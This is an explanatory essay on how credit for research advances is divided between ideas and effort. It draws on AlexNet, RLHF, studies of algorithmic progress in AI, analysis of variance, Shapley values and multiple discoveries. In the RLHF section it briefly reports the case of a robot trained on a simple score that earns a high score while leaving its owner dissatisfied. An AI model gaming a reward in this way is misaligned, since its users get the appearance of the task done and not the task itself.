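# Did ideas or effort produce a research advance? Methods for assigning credit, and their reliability for AI alignment

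## Ideas, effort and the question of credit

Historians, economists and scientists have tried to explain why research advances came when they did. Some credit a new idea and others credit more labour, money, data or computing power, though most advances involved both. The question matters in practice because a funder who thinks a field lacks ideas will spend differently from one who thinks it lacks workers and machines.

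AlexNet, a neural network that recognises the contents of photographs, is a good first case. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers (60 million in AlexNet) that a training procedure sets from examples. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, graduate students at the University of Toronto, and their adviser Geoffrey Hinton entered AlexNet in a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Their entry's five best guesses missed the right label on 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The museum historian Hansen Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, writes that almost none of the leading computer vision papers used neural networks before AlexNet, and almost all did afterwards.

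One can credit this advance to insight. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton list the techniques that set their network apart. They gave each artificial neuron the response f(x) = max(0, x), called a rectified linear unit or ReLU, in place of the usual smooth curve, and a small test network then reached a set level of accuracy six times faster. They used dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training so that no neuron can rely on particular others. They report that several smaller changes each cut the error rate on the network's single best guess by 0.4 to 1.7 percentage points. However, the largest of these gains came from spreading the network over two graphics processors (GPUs) so that it could be bigger, so at least one of the listed techniques depended on extra hardware.

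Krizhevsky and his two co-authors also credit data and computation, in a prologue and epilogue they added for a 2017 reprint. Their network descended from designs that many groups had studied in the 1980s. Those designs disappointed at the time because they "needed far more labeled data and hugely more computation". The data came from ImageNet, about 15 million photographs that online workers labelled for a project led by Fei-Fei Li at Stanford. The epilogue calls this dataset the "essential missing ingredient". The network trained for five to six days on two graphics cards in Krizhevsky's bedroom at his parents' house. In 2012 the three already expected better results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets".

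### Definitions and hard cases

Both stories are true, so choosing between them requires defining some terms carefully. An *advance* is a result that lets a field do or know something it could not before. An *idea* is the information that, once stated, tells a competent researcher what to try. An idea need not be new, so the formula for the ReLU would count even if it were forty years old. *Effort* is the labour, money, data and computing power that people use to find, test and carry out ideas. *Scaled effort* is a large increase in effort along a direction already known.

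The categories of ideas and effort only partly match the ones that AI researchers use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, names compute, data and algorithmic efficiency as the key factors behind past progress in AI. Compute and data are clearly effort. Algorithmic efficiency is a mixture, because it depends on ideas but researchers also use a great deal of labour and computing power to find efficient algorithms.

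Some cases are hard to classify as idea or effort, such as a proposal to scale something up. When Li began ImageNet, she meant to collect pictures for every noun in English. In 2007 a mentor told her, "I think you've taken this idea way too far", as reported in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. Her proposal was an idea, since one sentence of it tells a competent researcher what to do. Labelling the pictures was scaled effort. It seems best to record the two separately and then ask how many other people already had the proposal. The testimony on that is mixed. Li recalls that before ImageNet "people did not believe in data", while the AlexNet paper describes the shortcomings of small image datasets as widely recognised. Both may be right, since a researcher can recognise a shortage of data without wanting to spend years fixing it.

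Other ideas turn up only after someone has tried hundreds of options. Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting AlexNet's settings and retraining it. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a more extreme case at the AI company Anthropic. They set nine AI agents to work on how to get the best performance from a strong model when the only labels for training it come from a weaker one. The agents spent a total of 800 hours, costing roughly $18,000, proposing methods, running experiments and submitting answers for scoring as often as they liked. One method they found is to check how well each label fits the strong model's own internal grouping of the examples, keep the half that fits best and train on that. Anyone in the field could act on that sentence, so by the definition it is an idea. But a short statement can come from a long and expensive search, and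 someone who sees only the statement will underrate the effort.

The opposite case is an idea that everybody could have tried but hardly anybody did. *A Survey of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes the ReLU as an old proposal that nobody pursued until AlexNet. (Its age depends on whose work one counts; the AlexNet paper credits work from 2010.) Training a many-layered network from random starting values is a bigger example. The standard training algorithm had been known since the 1980s, but many researchers had wrongly concluded that the task was too difficult. They knew what to try but had no reason to expect it to work. They also lacked a *prerequisite*, meaning a tool, result or scale of resources that an advance requires. An attempt in 1990 would probably have failed for lack of data and computing power, and the failure would have looked like evidence against the idea.

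### Recognition, cause and marginal return

Arguments about credit often run together three questions: who deserves recognition, what caused the advance, and what more of one input would have produced.

Recognition is a question of who deserves credit. Hinton summarized the AlexNet project to Hsu as "Ilya thought we should do it, Alex made it work", and Hinton himself got the Nobel Prize. On that account, the proposal, the execution and the honour went to three different people. The 2017 epilogue also credits the pioneers who had spent many years developing this kind of network. People settle such claims by norms of priority and fairness, and a scientist can deserve full honours for a discovery even if somebody else would have made it soon afterwards.

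The usual measure of a contribution's causal role is *counterfactual impact*, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, often expressed as time saved. AlexNet had a close rival in DanNet, a network of the same general type that Dan Cireşan and others had built in Switzerland and trained on GPUs. In 2011 DanNet won four image-recognition contests, all on datasets smaller than ImageNet. If, without the Toronto group that built AlexNet, someone would have applied a system like DanNet to ImageNet a year later, the group's counterfactual impact would be about one year, however good its work was. Nobody knows the true figure. The contributions of the inputs are harder to separate than those of the people. As Hsu puts it, the deep networks, the big dataset and the GPUs each needed the others, so removing any one of them would have stopped or delayed the whole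 advance, and the share of credit each gets depends on the method used to calculate it.

The ImageNet contest gives some evidence about the marginal return on a single input. It began in 2010, and for two years entrants had the large dataset but mostly kept using older methods. In that time, the best published error rate on the 2010 test images, allowing five guesses per image, fell from 28.2% to 25.7%. AlexNet then reached 17.0%. DanNet had the network and the GPUs but not the large dataset, and it did not change the field's direction. It seems that neither more data nor better networks achieved much alone. This was not a controlled experiment, since the teams and their skills differed, but it suggests that the return on one input depended heavily on the supply of the others.

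Economists usually cannot observe progress in algorithms directly, so they estimate it as the growth in capability that growth in compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) writes the conventional assumption as C = A × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used in training. It then considers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only until A equals T, after which capability stays at T². If T is 100 and A is 10, then C is 1,000, and doubling either A or T gives 2,000, which makes the two inputs look equally productive. Raising A to 100 with T unchanged increases C to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 leaves C at 10,000. Under this alternative, a historian could correctly credit better algorithms with a tenfold gain, but a funder who paid for further improvements for that reason would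 get no increase in capability.

Real algorithms seem to lie somewhere between these assumptions. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured the *compute-equivalent gain* of several innovations, which is the factor by which a better training method cuts the computation needed for the same performance. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation at a lenient performance target and 29 times less at a stricter one, which takes more computation to reach. Most of the other changes they tested gave less than a twofold gain each. The experiments used small models, with at most 29 million adjustable numbers, so applying the results to large models is extrapolation. Still, the same idea gave a larger gain to whoever had more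 computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also raises the possibility that researchers developed algorithms suited to large scale because computing budgets were growing.

Anyone deciding whether more researchers, human or automated, would speed up a field needs to know their marginal return. Knowing who deserved a prize in 2012 does not help with that decision, and knowing what caused a past advance helps only if the same shortage still holds the field back.

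### Alignment and RLHF

*Alignment* is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Intentions are hard to write down as something a computer can maximise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that is to clean a table. A programmer can devise a simple score that roughly captures a clean table, but a robot trained on it will often earn a high score while leaving its owner dissatisfied. Whether more workers would speed up research on such problems is unsettled. Wen and colleagues write that progress in alignment is "bottlenecked by human researchers", because promising directions far outnumber the people to follow them, and they propose automated researchers as a remedy. They also expect the bottleneck to move towards designing good measures of success. Their own problem came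 with a numerical score, which, as they point out, most alignment research lacks. When they tried one of the agents' best methods in the company's production training system, the gain was half a point, too small to tell from noise, though they suspect a fault in their attempt was to blame.

*RLHF*, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is one of the best-known techniques to come out of this research. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can, and RLHF learns that reward from people's comparisons of the system's outputs. In the version of Christiano and colleagues, the system acts in a video game or a simulated robot body. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and marks the better one. A second network, the reward predictor, assigns a reward to every moment of a clip. Write R₁ and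 R₂ for the totals over the two clips. The predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is then

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

If the predictor gives two clips total rewards of 3 and 1, it estimates a probability of about 88% that a person will prefer the first. Training adjusts the predictor so that its probabilities match people's choices. Meanwhile, the system practises to earn more of the predicted reward and supplies new clips for people to compare, and the cycle repeats. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, for which nobody had a good hand-written score. Developers later applied the same procedure to language models, using written answers instead of clips.

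RLHF raises the same difficulty as AlexNet. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that others had already considered the basic approach, and describe their key contribution as scaling human feedback up to *deep* reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks. That seems like scaled effort, but the work also involved a modest idea, which was to have people compare short clips of behaviour. Some earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole runs, and the switch to clips helped the 2017 team gather about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human hours. How much difference RLHF has made since then is disputed.

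### The methods

Researchers have five main methods for judging whether ideas or effort produced an advance. In counterfactual judgement, a historian estimates how long an advance would have taken without a given contributor, using evidence about rivals such as DanNet and about *multiples*, discoveries that several people made independently. Studies of lags and citations use dates and reference lists. A long wait between the last prerequisite and the discovery suggests that the field was missing an idea, while a short one suggests that it had been waiting for resources. In surveys, researchers say which inputs mattered, or what they would have achieved with more or less of one. Cost comparisons use spending records to calculate the *replication ratio*, the cost of repeating a result once its idea is known divided by the cost of first obtaining it. Experiments change ideas and effort separately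 and measure the results. For example, Wen and colleagues ran one team of nine agents with a different research direction assigned to each, and another team without assigned directions. The team with directions improved faster and finished with the higher score.

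## Why shares of credit depend on how they are computed

People who ask whether ideas or effort produced an advance often want the answer as a percentage, and sometimes that makes sense. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1974) describes two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, counting the bricks each laid is a fair measure of their contributions. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, someone could still compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks, but that would be an absurd measure of who did more.

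Lewontin was writing about genes and environment, but his argument applies to any causes that interact. For ideas and effort it goes like this:

1. A cause has a share of a result only if it produced some definite amount of that result, whatever the other causes were doing.
2. Two causes interact when the effect of one depends on how much of the other is present.
3. A cause that interacts with another therefore has no definite amount to its name. Its effect is large at one level of the other cause and small at another.
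4. Ideas and effort interact. An idea achieves nothing if nobody carries it out, and labour and computing power achieve more when people know what to try.

If all four premises are true, there is no fact about what percentage of an advance came from ideas. The ImageNet contest makes it hard to deny the premise that ideas and effort interact, because entrants who kept their old methods gained little from the huge dataset.

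Some causes in physics contribute definite amounts to an effect. In *Apportioning causal responsibility*, Sober (2010, first published in 1988) asks whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. We can answer this with classical physics because the gravitational force can be calculated from the masses and the electrical force from the charges, each without knowing the other. If gravity pulls with a force of 3 units and electricity pulls in the same direction with a force of 1, gravity accounts for three quarters of the acceleration. Nobody has a similar law for calculating what an idea would produce without any effort.

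### Shares of variation

Biologists and social scientists often avoid this problem by asking how much of the variation in height across a population is associated with variation in genes, instead of how much of one plant's height came from its genes. The usual technique, *analysis of variance*, divides the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) into a part for each cause, a part for their interaction and a part for random error. Lewontin's main objection is that the result describes one population at one time, but people mistake it for a description of how the causes work.

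For example, suppose that every research laboratory's output equals its ideas multiplied by its effort, with no random error. In one country, laboratories score 1 or 2 for ideas and 1 or 4 for effort, in all four combinations. In a richer country, they also score 1 or 2 for ideas, but 4 or 5 for effort.

| Effort levels | Outputs | Variance due to ideas | Due to effort | Due to interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
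| 1 or 4 | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 22% | 70% | 8% |
| 4 or 5 | 4, 5, 8, 10 | 89% | 10% | 1% |

Research works the same way in both countries, yet a statistician would report that effort matters most in one and ideas in the other. The interaction also looks negligible in the rich country, although ideas and effort interact completely in both. Lewontin warns that interactions usually look negligible when a population covers only a narrow range of conditions. He also notes that removing a source of variation can increase the total variance. For example, if every laboratory in the rich country gets an effort of 5, the variance of output rises from 5.7 to 6.25, because good ideas are worth more when effort is higher.

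So a large share of variance is a poor guide to what an intervention would do. Genes can account for all the variation in a trait within a population, yet a simple change in the environment can still alter the trait completely. Lewontin's example is inherited disorders of metabolism.

The philosopher Robert Northcott's *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006) reports wide agreement that dividing credit between genes and environment makes no sense for a single organism, though one of them may well be responsible for more of the variation in a population. Elsewhere, Northcott takes the criticism further, arguing that analysis of variance is ill-suited to measuring the strength of causes at all.

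Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, objects that Lewontin's own examples fail to separate effects from measurable factors. The distinction matters for research because effort can be measured in hours and dollars, but nobody has a unit for ideas apart from the results they lead to. Saying that a field's ideas went "from 1 to 2" only means that the same effort now produces twice as much.

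Lewontin wants people to study the *norm of reaction*, a table of the outcome for every combination of genes and environment. Such tables are rare even for animals. He reproduces one that shows how well fruit fly larvae with different chromosomes survive at three temperatures. Many of the chromosomes change rank as the temperature changes, so the best one at one temperature is not the best at another. The equivalent for research would be a table of results for every combination of ideas and effort, but the historical record covers only a few of those combinations.

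This argument rules out shares of credit, but the effect of changing one input is still meaningful. If output is ideas times effort, a laboratory with ideas of 2 and effort of 4 would produce 4 less with ideas of 1, and 2 more with one more unit of effort. Because the inputs interact, these counterfactual and marginal effects depend on the levels of the other inputs, and the effects of removing each input need not add up to the total output.

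### Dividing one gain four ways

Suppose a field's output is again ideas times effort. If ideas go from 1 to 2 and effort goes from 1 to 4, output goes from 1 to 8, a gain of 7. Better ideas alone would have added 1, and extra effort alone 3. The remaining 3 appear only because both changed, and the disagreement is about how to divide them between ideas and effort.

| Rule | Credit to ideas | Credit to effort | Share due to ideas |
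|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas change first | 1 | 6 | 1/7 (14%) |
| Effort changes first | 4 | 3 | 4/7 (57%) |
| Shapley value | 2.5 | 4.5 | 36% |
| Logarithms | 1 doubling | 2 doublings | 1/3 (33%) |

Crediting changes in the order they happened gives the whole interaction between them to the last one. This may explain some of the appeal of stories about insight. When a clever technique arrives in a field that already has the data and the machines, output rises sharply as soon as someone uses it, and the technique seems responsible for the whole increase. If the technique had come first and the machines later, the same final result would seem to be due to spending.

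The *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory, averages a contributor's credit over every possible order of adding the contributors. Here there are two orders, so ideas get the average of 1 and 4. The shares always add up to 100%, and the method splits the interaction equally between ideas and effort. In effect, it drops the premise that a cause needs a definite amount of its own and gives it an average instead. The weakness is that the average depends on how the accountant lists the inputs. Suppose effort rose from 1 to 4 because labour and computing power each doubled. If the accountant lists those two separately, there are three inputs that each doubled, so each gets a third. The share of ideas falls from 36% to 33%, though nothing about the research has changed.

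Taking logarithms makes the shares independent of order, because it turns multiplication into addition. If ideas doubled output and effort quadrupled it, the eightfold gain is three doublings, one from ideas and two from effort, whichever came first. This is probably the best convention when output is the product of the inputs. But it counts doublings rather than units of output, so an increase from 1 to 2 counts the same as one from 4 to 8. The shares also depend on order again if the inputs interact in some way other than multiplication, as they appear to do in AI.

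The four rules agree about the old output, the new output and what would have happened if only one input had changed, and none of them is a mistake. In this example, the choice of rule changes the answer by a factor of four, so a historian's percentage is incomplete without the rule used to compute it.

### Elasticity and the production of ideas

Economists usually put the question differently. They write down an *idea production function*, an equation for how fast new ideas appear given the work people put into finding them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adapts a standard version from the economist Charles Jones (1995), which is often written as

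$$\dot{A} = L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here A is the level of technology (in AI, the efficiency of the algorithms), the dotted A is the improvement per year, and L is research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. The exponent 1 − β determines whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to make.

In this equation, ideas are both an input alongside effort and a product of it, which makes credit even harder to divide. If a decade of well-funded searching produced the ideas that doubled a field's output, a historian can credit the doubling to the ideas or to the funding.

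*Research productivity* is the growth rate of technology divided by the amount of research effort. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues popularized this measure in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, then once technology has improved fourfold, the same researchers produce half the percentage growth they used to. Research productivity has halved, and the field needs twice as many researchers to keep up its old growth rate. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, something similar has happened in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady growth has needed ever more research effort. Falling research productivity means that each further percentage point of growth takes more research, not that ideas had little to do with the growth.

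The exponents are examples of *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input while the others stay fixed. In symbols, the elasticity of output Y with respect to input X is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\partial \log Y}{\partial \log X}$$

When output is ideas times effort, both elasticities are 1 at every point. In the example above, this holds under all four rules for dividing the gain, because calculating an elasticity doesn't require dividing the gain. A funder who knows both elasticities, and what a 1% increase in each input would cost, can also work out where the next dollar would do the most good, which they couldn't do from shares of past credit.

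Like the analysis of variance that Lewontin criticised, elasticity is a local measure, so it can change as the inputs change. The difference is that a funder's decision is also local, since it starts from the inputs the field has now.

Spending records offer one way to estimate elasticities. A laboratory might spend $300 million on research, including $100 million on researchers. If it has divided its budget well, the last dollar buys the same amount of research wherever it goes, because otherwise managers would move it. Hiring 1% more researchers costs $1 million, a third of a percent of the budget. If doubling every input would double research effort, this hiring should raise research effort by about a third of a percent, so the elasticity equals researchers' share of spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that researchers' pay was about a third of the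 cost of developing leading AI models. If managers choose badly, the share still shows what they believed an extra researcher was worth, though this is less useful.

### How much did algorithms improve?

AI offers an unusually good test of these ideas because researchers can retrain old designs and measure the difference, usually as a compute-equivalent gain. Ho and colleagues (2024) analysed hundreds of past language models to estimate this gain. Gundlach and colleagues report the estimate as a roughly 22,000-fold increase in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023.

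A gain of that size could come from many small ideas, a few big ones or something else. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out with *ablation*, taking a component out of a working system to see how much worse it gets. They began with a small transformer of 3.6 million parameters (adjustable numbers) built from modern parts. They replaced one part at a time with an alternative, usually an older one, readjusted the size of the training steps, and measured how much more computation the network needed to reach the same prediction error.

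The gains from individual parts were modest. A newer response function for the artificial neurons saved a factor of 1.17, and a better way of encoding word order saved a factor of 1.44. Changing where the network rescales its internal signals saved a factor of 1.87, and a better procedure for updating the parameters saved a factor of 1.67. The choice of schedule for the training step size made less than a 5% difference.

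Multiplying the individual gains, including the gain from switching from the older LSTM design to an early transformer, predicts a total gain of 21.7. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the complete modern transformer with the LSTM, they found 7.9. They explain the shortfall by analogy with a car. A Model T engine might perform much worse in a modern car than in a Model T, because nothing else in the modern car suits it. Someone who tested each part this way would overrate every part. The same problem occurs in the invented field above, where removing the better ideas reduces the gain by 4 and removing the extra effort reduces it by 6. Those reductions add up to 10, but the whole gain was only 7.

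The size of the shortfall is uncertain. For the changes made after the first transformers, multiplying the individual gains predicts a combined gain of 3.55. Gundlach and colleagues report a measured gain of 1.33 from curves fitted across many model sizes. When they use individual training runs instead, a footnote gives 2.7, which is much closer to the prediction.

Either way, these gains are far below 22,000. The total at small scale is about 76, even including generous estimates from other papers for better data, better ways of splitting text into units, and *mixture-of-experts* designs (which use only part of the network for each input).

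### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues think that most of the missing gain depends on scale. They trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes and fitted the curve

$$\text{error} - 1.9 = k\,C^{-a}$$

to the best results, where C is the computation used, k is a constant and 1.9 is their estimate of the error that no model can remove. The exponent a was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To keep pace, the LSTM's computation must therefore grow as the transformer's computation raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. Every tenfold increase in the transformer's budget multiplies the LSTM's by about 24, so the transformer's advantage grows by a factor of about 2.4. An early transformer without the later improvements had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one, which suggests that those improvements give roughly the same gain at any scale.

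The other change that depends on scale is in how developers divide a computing budget between network size and training data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase into a bigger network. With ten times the computation, their rule makes the network about 5.4 times bigger and the dataset only 1.9 times bigger. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. Their recommendation, called "Chinchilla" after the model they trained with it, is an idea, but its value depends on the size of the budget.

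Gundlach and colleagues extend the fitted curves to a typical large training run of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations, and estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold. The move from LSTMs to transformers contributes a factor of 352, and the Chinchilla rule a factor of 3.7. All the scale-independent improvements together contribute a factor of only 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the gain, and the move to transformers alone accounts for 72%.

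The 88% also depends on the rule used to compute it. The remaining improvements get 12% in logarithms. They get 61% of the total gain if they are counted last, because they raise it from about 1,300 to 3,360, and about 0.05% if they are counted first, because they raise it from 1 to 2.6. Logarithms seem the most sensible choice here because the factors multiply in this reconstruction. But a developer without the smaller improvements would still have needed 2.6 times the computation, so the 88% doesn't show that they hardly mattered.

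Even on a logarithmic scale, the division of credit between algorithms and computing power depends on which is counted first. Measured by the computation an LSTM would need to match each system, moving from an LSTM trained with 10¹⁶ operations to a modern system trained with 1.3 × 10²² is worth about 9.6 factors of ten. If computing power grows first, the new algorithms then add a factor of 3,360, or 3.5 factors of ten, and get 37% of the credit. If the algorithms come first, they get only 13%, because Gundlach and colleagues estimate that they add a factor of only about 20, or 1.3 factors of ten, at 10¹⁶ operations. Computing power gets the rest, although much of its effect is to make the new algorithms more valuable.

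Computing budgets for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year. If the transformer's advantage increases with the budget, measured algorithmic efficiency can rise every year without anyone having a new idea. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with the same method on growing budgets. Their efficiency improves by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a constant factor of two when measured against ordinary transformers. Both measurements are correct, so a rate of algorithmic progress is meaningful only relative to a named reference algorithm.

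The experiments behind the reconstruction covered runs of around 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ operations, so the 2023 figure extends the curves by a factor of roughly 100,000. With so large an extrapolation, small errors in the exponents greatly change the estimate. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the curves tied to their measurements at 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they did not tie the curves to a measurement, it ranged from 17 to more than two million. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every case, so the finding that progress was concentrated is more reliable than the figure of 3,360.

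Careful tuning might also narrow the gap between LSTMs and transformers, because researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and have hardly studied how to scale LSTMs. Similarly, researchers long thought one older procedure for updating parameters was much worse for transformers than its modern replacement, until a later study found settings that nearly eliminated the difference. Gundlach and colleagues also did no experiments on training data. Nobody knows how many developers followed the 2020 rule for dividing their budgets, so estimates of the Chinchilla rule's historical effect are partly guesswork.

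The remaining gap between 3,360 and 22,000 is a factor of 6.5. Better data, better ways of splitting text and many small ideas may explain it, or the 22,000 estimate may be too high. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Parker Whitfill (2025) that models with more efficient algorithms also tended to have more computing power, and that correcting for this could cut the estimate roughly tenfold. That would bring it to about 2,200, below the reconstructed 3,360.

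### Algorithms and compute as separate multipliers

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that Gundlach and colleagues have shown with these experiments that the conventional equation for capability, C = A × T, is misspecified, meaning that it has the wrong form and more data will not fix it.

Under the paper's own alternative, in which better algorithms help only until A equals T, the conventional method can attribute to algorithms a gain that came entirely from compute. Suppose that A stays at 1,000, so algorithms don't improve, while compute rises from 10 to 100. Capability is then T², and rises from 100 to 10,000. An economist who divides capability by compute gets 10 before and 100 afterwards, and reports a tenfold improvement in algorithms. Throughout this range, the elasticity of capability is 0 with respect to algorithms and 2 with respect to compute, while the conventional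 equation puts both at 1.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the evidence against the conventional equation conclusive. That seems fair as a claim that the equation is wrong, at least for LSTMs and transformers as Gundlach and colleagues trained them. The equation implies that the transformer's advantage is the same at every scale, but the advantage differed between the two performance targets they measured directly. Estimates of how wrong the equation is at the scale of today's largest models rely on extrapolation and carry the uncertainty described above.

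The error carries over into estimates of what more research would achieve. When algorithms and research effort both grow at steady rates, dividing the growth rate of algorithms by that of effort gives the return on research, which is the long-run percentage improvement in algorithms for each 1% of extra effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes that both roughly triple each year, which gives a return of 1. It also quotes rates from the 2025 version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues, in which algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones. With those rates, the returns are about 0.83 and 0.37. Someone with a small computing budget would gain a little over a third as much from the field's research as the standard figure implies. These numbers also depend on a guess about effort, because AI companies do not publish how they divide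 their research spending between people and computing power.

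## Judging what would have happened without a discovery

A percentage of credit depends on the rule that produced it. Historians can avoid dividing anything up by asking how much later a result would have arrived without a particular contribution. Counterfactual impact is then the delay avoided, multiplied by the value of having the result over that time. If the result is worth v a year, its best substitute is worth s a year and the delay is D years, the impact is

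$$I = (v - s) \times D$$

Nobody can observe D, so a historian has to estimate it, in roughly four steps:

1. Remove the contribution, and leave everything before it unchanged.
2. List who else was working on the problem and how close they were.
3. Estimate when the first of them would have got there.
4. Ask whether some other method would have served in the meantime.

Suppose a laboratory publishes a method worth $10 million a year. After reading the rivals' papers, a historian estimates a 30% chance that a rival would have published the method one year later, a 50% chance four years later, and a 20% chance twenty years later. The expected delay is 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.2 × 20 = 6.3 years, which makes the laboratory's impact $63 million. If an older method would have provided 60% of the benefit, the impact falls to about $25 million.

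Most of the 6.3-year expected delay comes from the 20% chance of a very long wait. If the historian cuts that chance to 5% and moves the other 15% to the four-year case, the expected delay drops to 3.9 years. The long wait is also the hardest part to estimate, because rivals' papers show who was close but not how long everyone else would have needed.

The value of a discovery includes the later work that depends on it, so a two-year delay can set a whole line of research back two years. But a discovery can also come very early and have almost no impact. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in the 1860s, but hardly anyone used them until other biologists rediscovered them around 1900, so genetics would probably have begun at about the same time without him.

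The answer also depends on what the historian removes. Newton and Leibniz developed calculus independently, so removing either one would have caused little delay. The essay *Leading The Parade* argues that removing both would not have caused much delay either, since it would be surprising if two people developed it at about the same time and nobody else was close. One critic replied that perhaps only five people alive at the time could have done it. If so, losing two would have mattered a lot. Both sides are guessing how many people were capable of it, which the second step is supposed to establish.

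### The argument from multiples

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas compiled a list of nearly 150 multiples, which are discoveries that several people made independently at about the same time. Robert Merton later collected 264. Such lists support the argument that whoever made a discovery first was replaceable. Multiples would be a remarkable coincidence unless the necessary knowledge and tools were already available, and once they are available and enough people are looking, somebody will make the discovery.

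Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, writes that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" under these conditions. He even proposed that singletons are the exception and need a special explanation, a view that *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) calls Merton's Hypothesis. But Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that the people who compiled lists of multiples did not try to survey all discoveries, so the lists show that multiples are possible, not that they are the rule.

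The argument also needs a rule for what counts as the same discovery. *Re-inventing Willis* traces the history of several mathematical models and counts a rediscovery only when someone found the same thing in the same way. For example, George Yule in 1925 and Herbert Simon in 1955 published related models of how a few items become far more common than the rest. The strict rule counts these as two discoveries, each rediscovered twice, whereas a looser rule would count them as one discovery made six times. Even under the strict rule, many discoveries were made more than once, sometimes after a long gap. In the 1840s, Bienaymé and Cournot worked out the mathematics of how family lines grow or die out, and Galton and Watson did so again nearly thirty years later.

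Judging sameness case by case is slow, so researchers have tried to find multiples automatically from citations. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, use the disruption index, which is high when later papers cite a paper without citing the work it built on:

$$D = \frac{N_i - N_j}{N_i + N_j + N_k}$$

In this formula, D is the index, which is not what it means in the formula for impact. Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, Nⱼ is the number that cite both, and Nₖ is the number that cite only the references. Li and colleagues selected 12,564 papers with at least 100 citations and an index above 0.2. They then looked for papers that shared the same most-cited reference, on the theory that such papers had independently replaced the same earlier work. For instance, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church both reformulated Kurt Gödel's theorems about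 the limits of formal proof.

However, two papers can replace the same predecessor with quite different discoveries. Li and colleagues show that a highly disruptive paper and its most-cited reference belong to the same field 62% of the time, compared with 1.5% by chance. That is good evidence that they share a subject, but a field such as molecular biology contains many different problems.

The index can also miss genuine multiples (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025, *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*). Suppose two teams make the same discovery, and 100 later papers cite both teams and nothing older. Each team's paper then has an index of 1, the maximum. If one team's paper also cites the other's, all 100 later papers cite both that paper and one of its references, so its index falls to −1, the minimum. Kim and colleagues developed a measure that uses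 the wider citation network. The ten landmark papers on which the two measures disagreed most all came from simultaneous discoveries or from studies that their authors had split across two papers. Split studies look like multiples in citation data, but they don't show whether anyone else was close to the discovery.

Many rivals stop when they learn that someone has beaten them, so a discovery that would soon have been a multiple is recorded as a singleton. This helps Merton's case, but it also makes his hypothesis, which he himself called "apparently incorrigible", hard to test. If every singleton might be a multiple cut short, no list of singletons can count against him.

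Finally, the discoverers may be less independent than they look. They often read the same papers and learned from the same teachers, who may have given them a crucial idea. John von Neumann found Gödel's second incompleteness theorem on his own, but only after hearing about the first, from which the second follows fairly directly. This suggests that Gödel was replaceable for the second theorem, but doesn't show that he was replaceable for the first, which was the larger step. Any search that groups papers by a shared reference will have this problem, because the multiples it finds will always have a common source.

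### Replaceable people and scarce ideas

Even a sound argument based on several people making the same discovery independently shows only that any one of them was replaceable. It doesn't show whether the field was short of ideas or of effort.

A problem whose solution depends on a lucky thought that could come at any time might take one researcher 200 years on average. Fifty researchers working separately would then need four years on average. If one of them left before the search started, the other 49 would need 4.08 years, so an average researcher brings the discovery forward by about one month.

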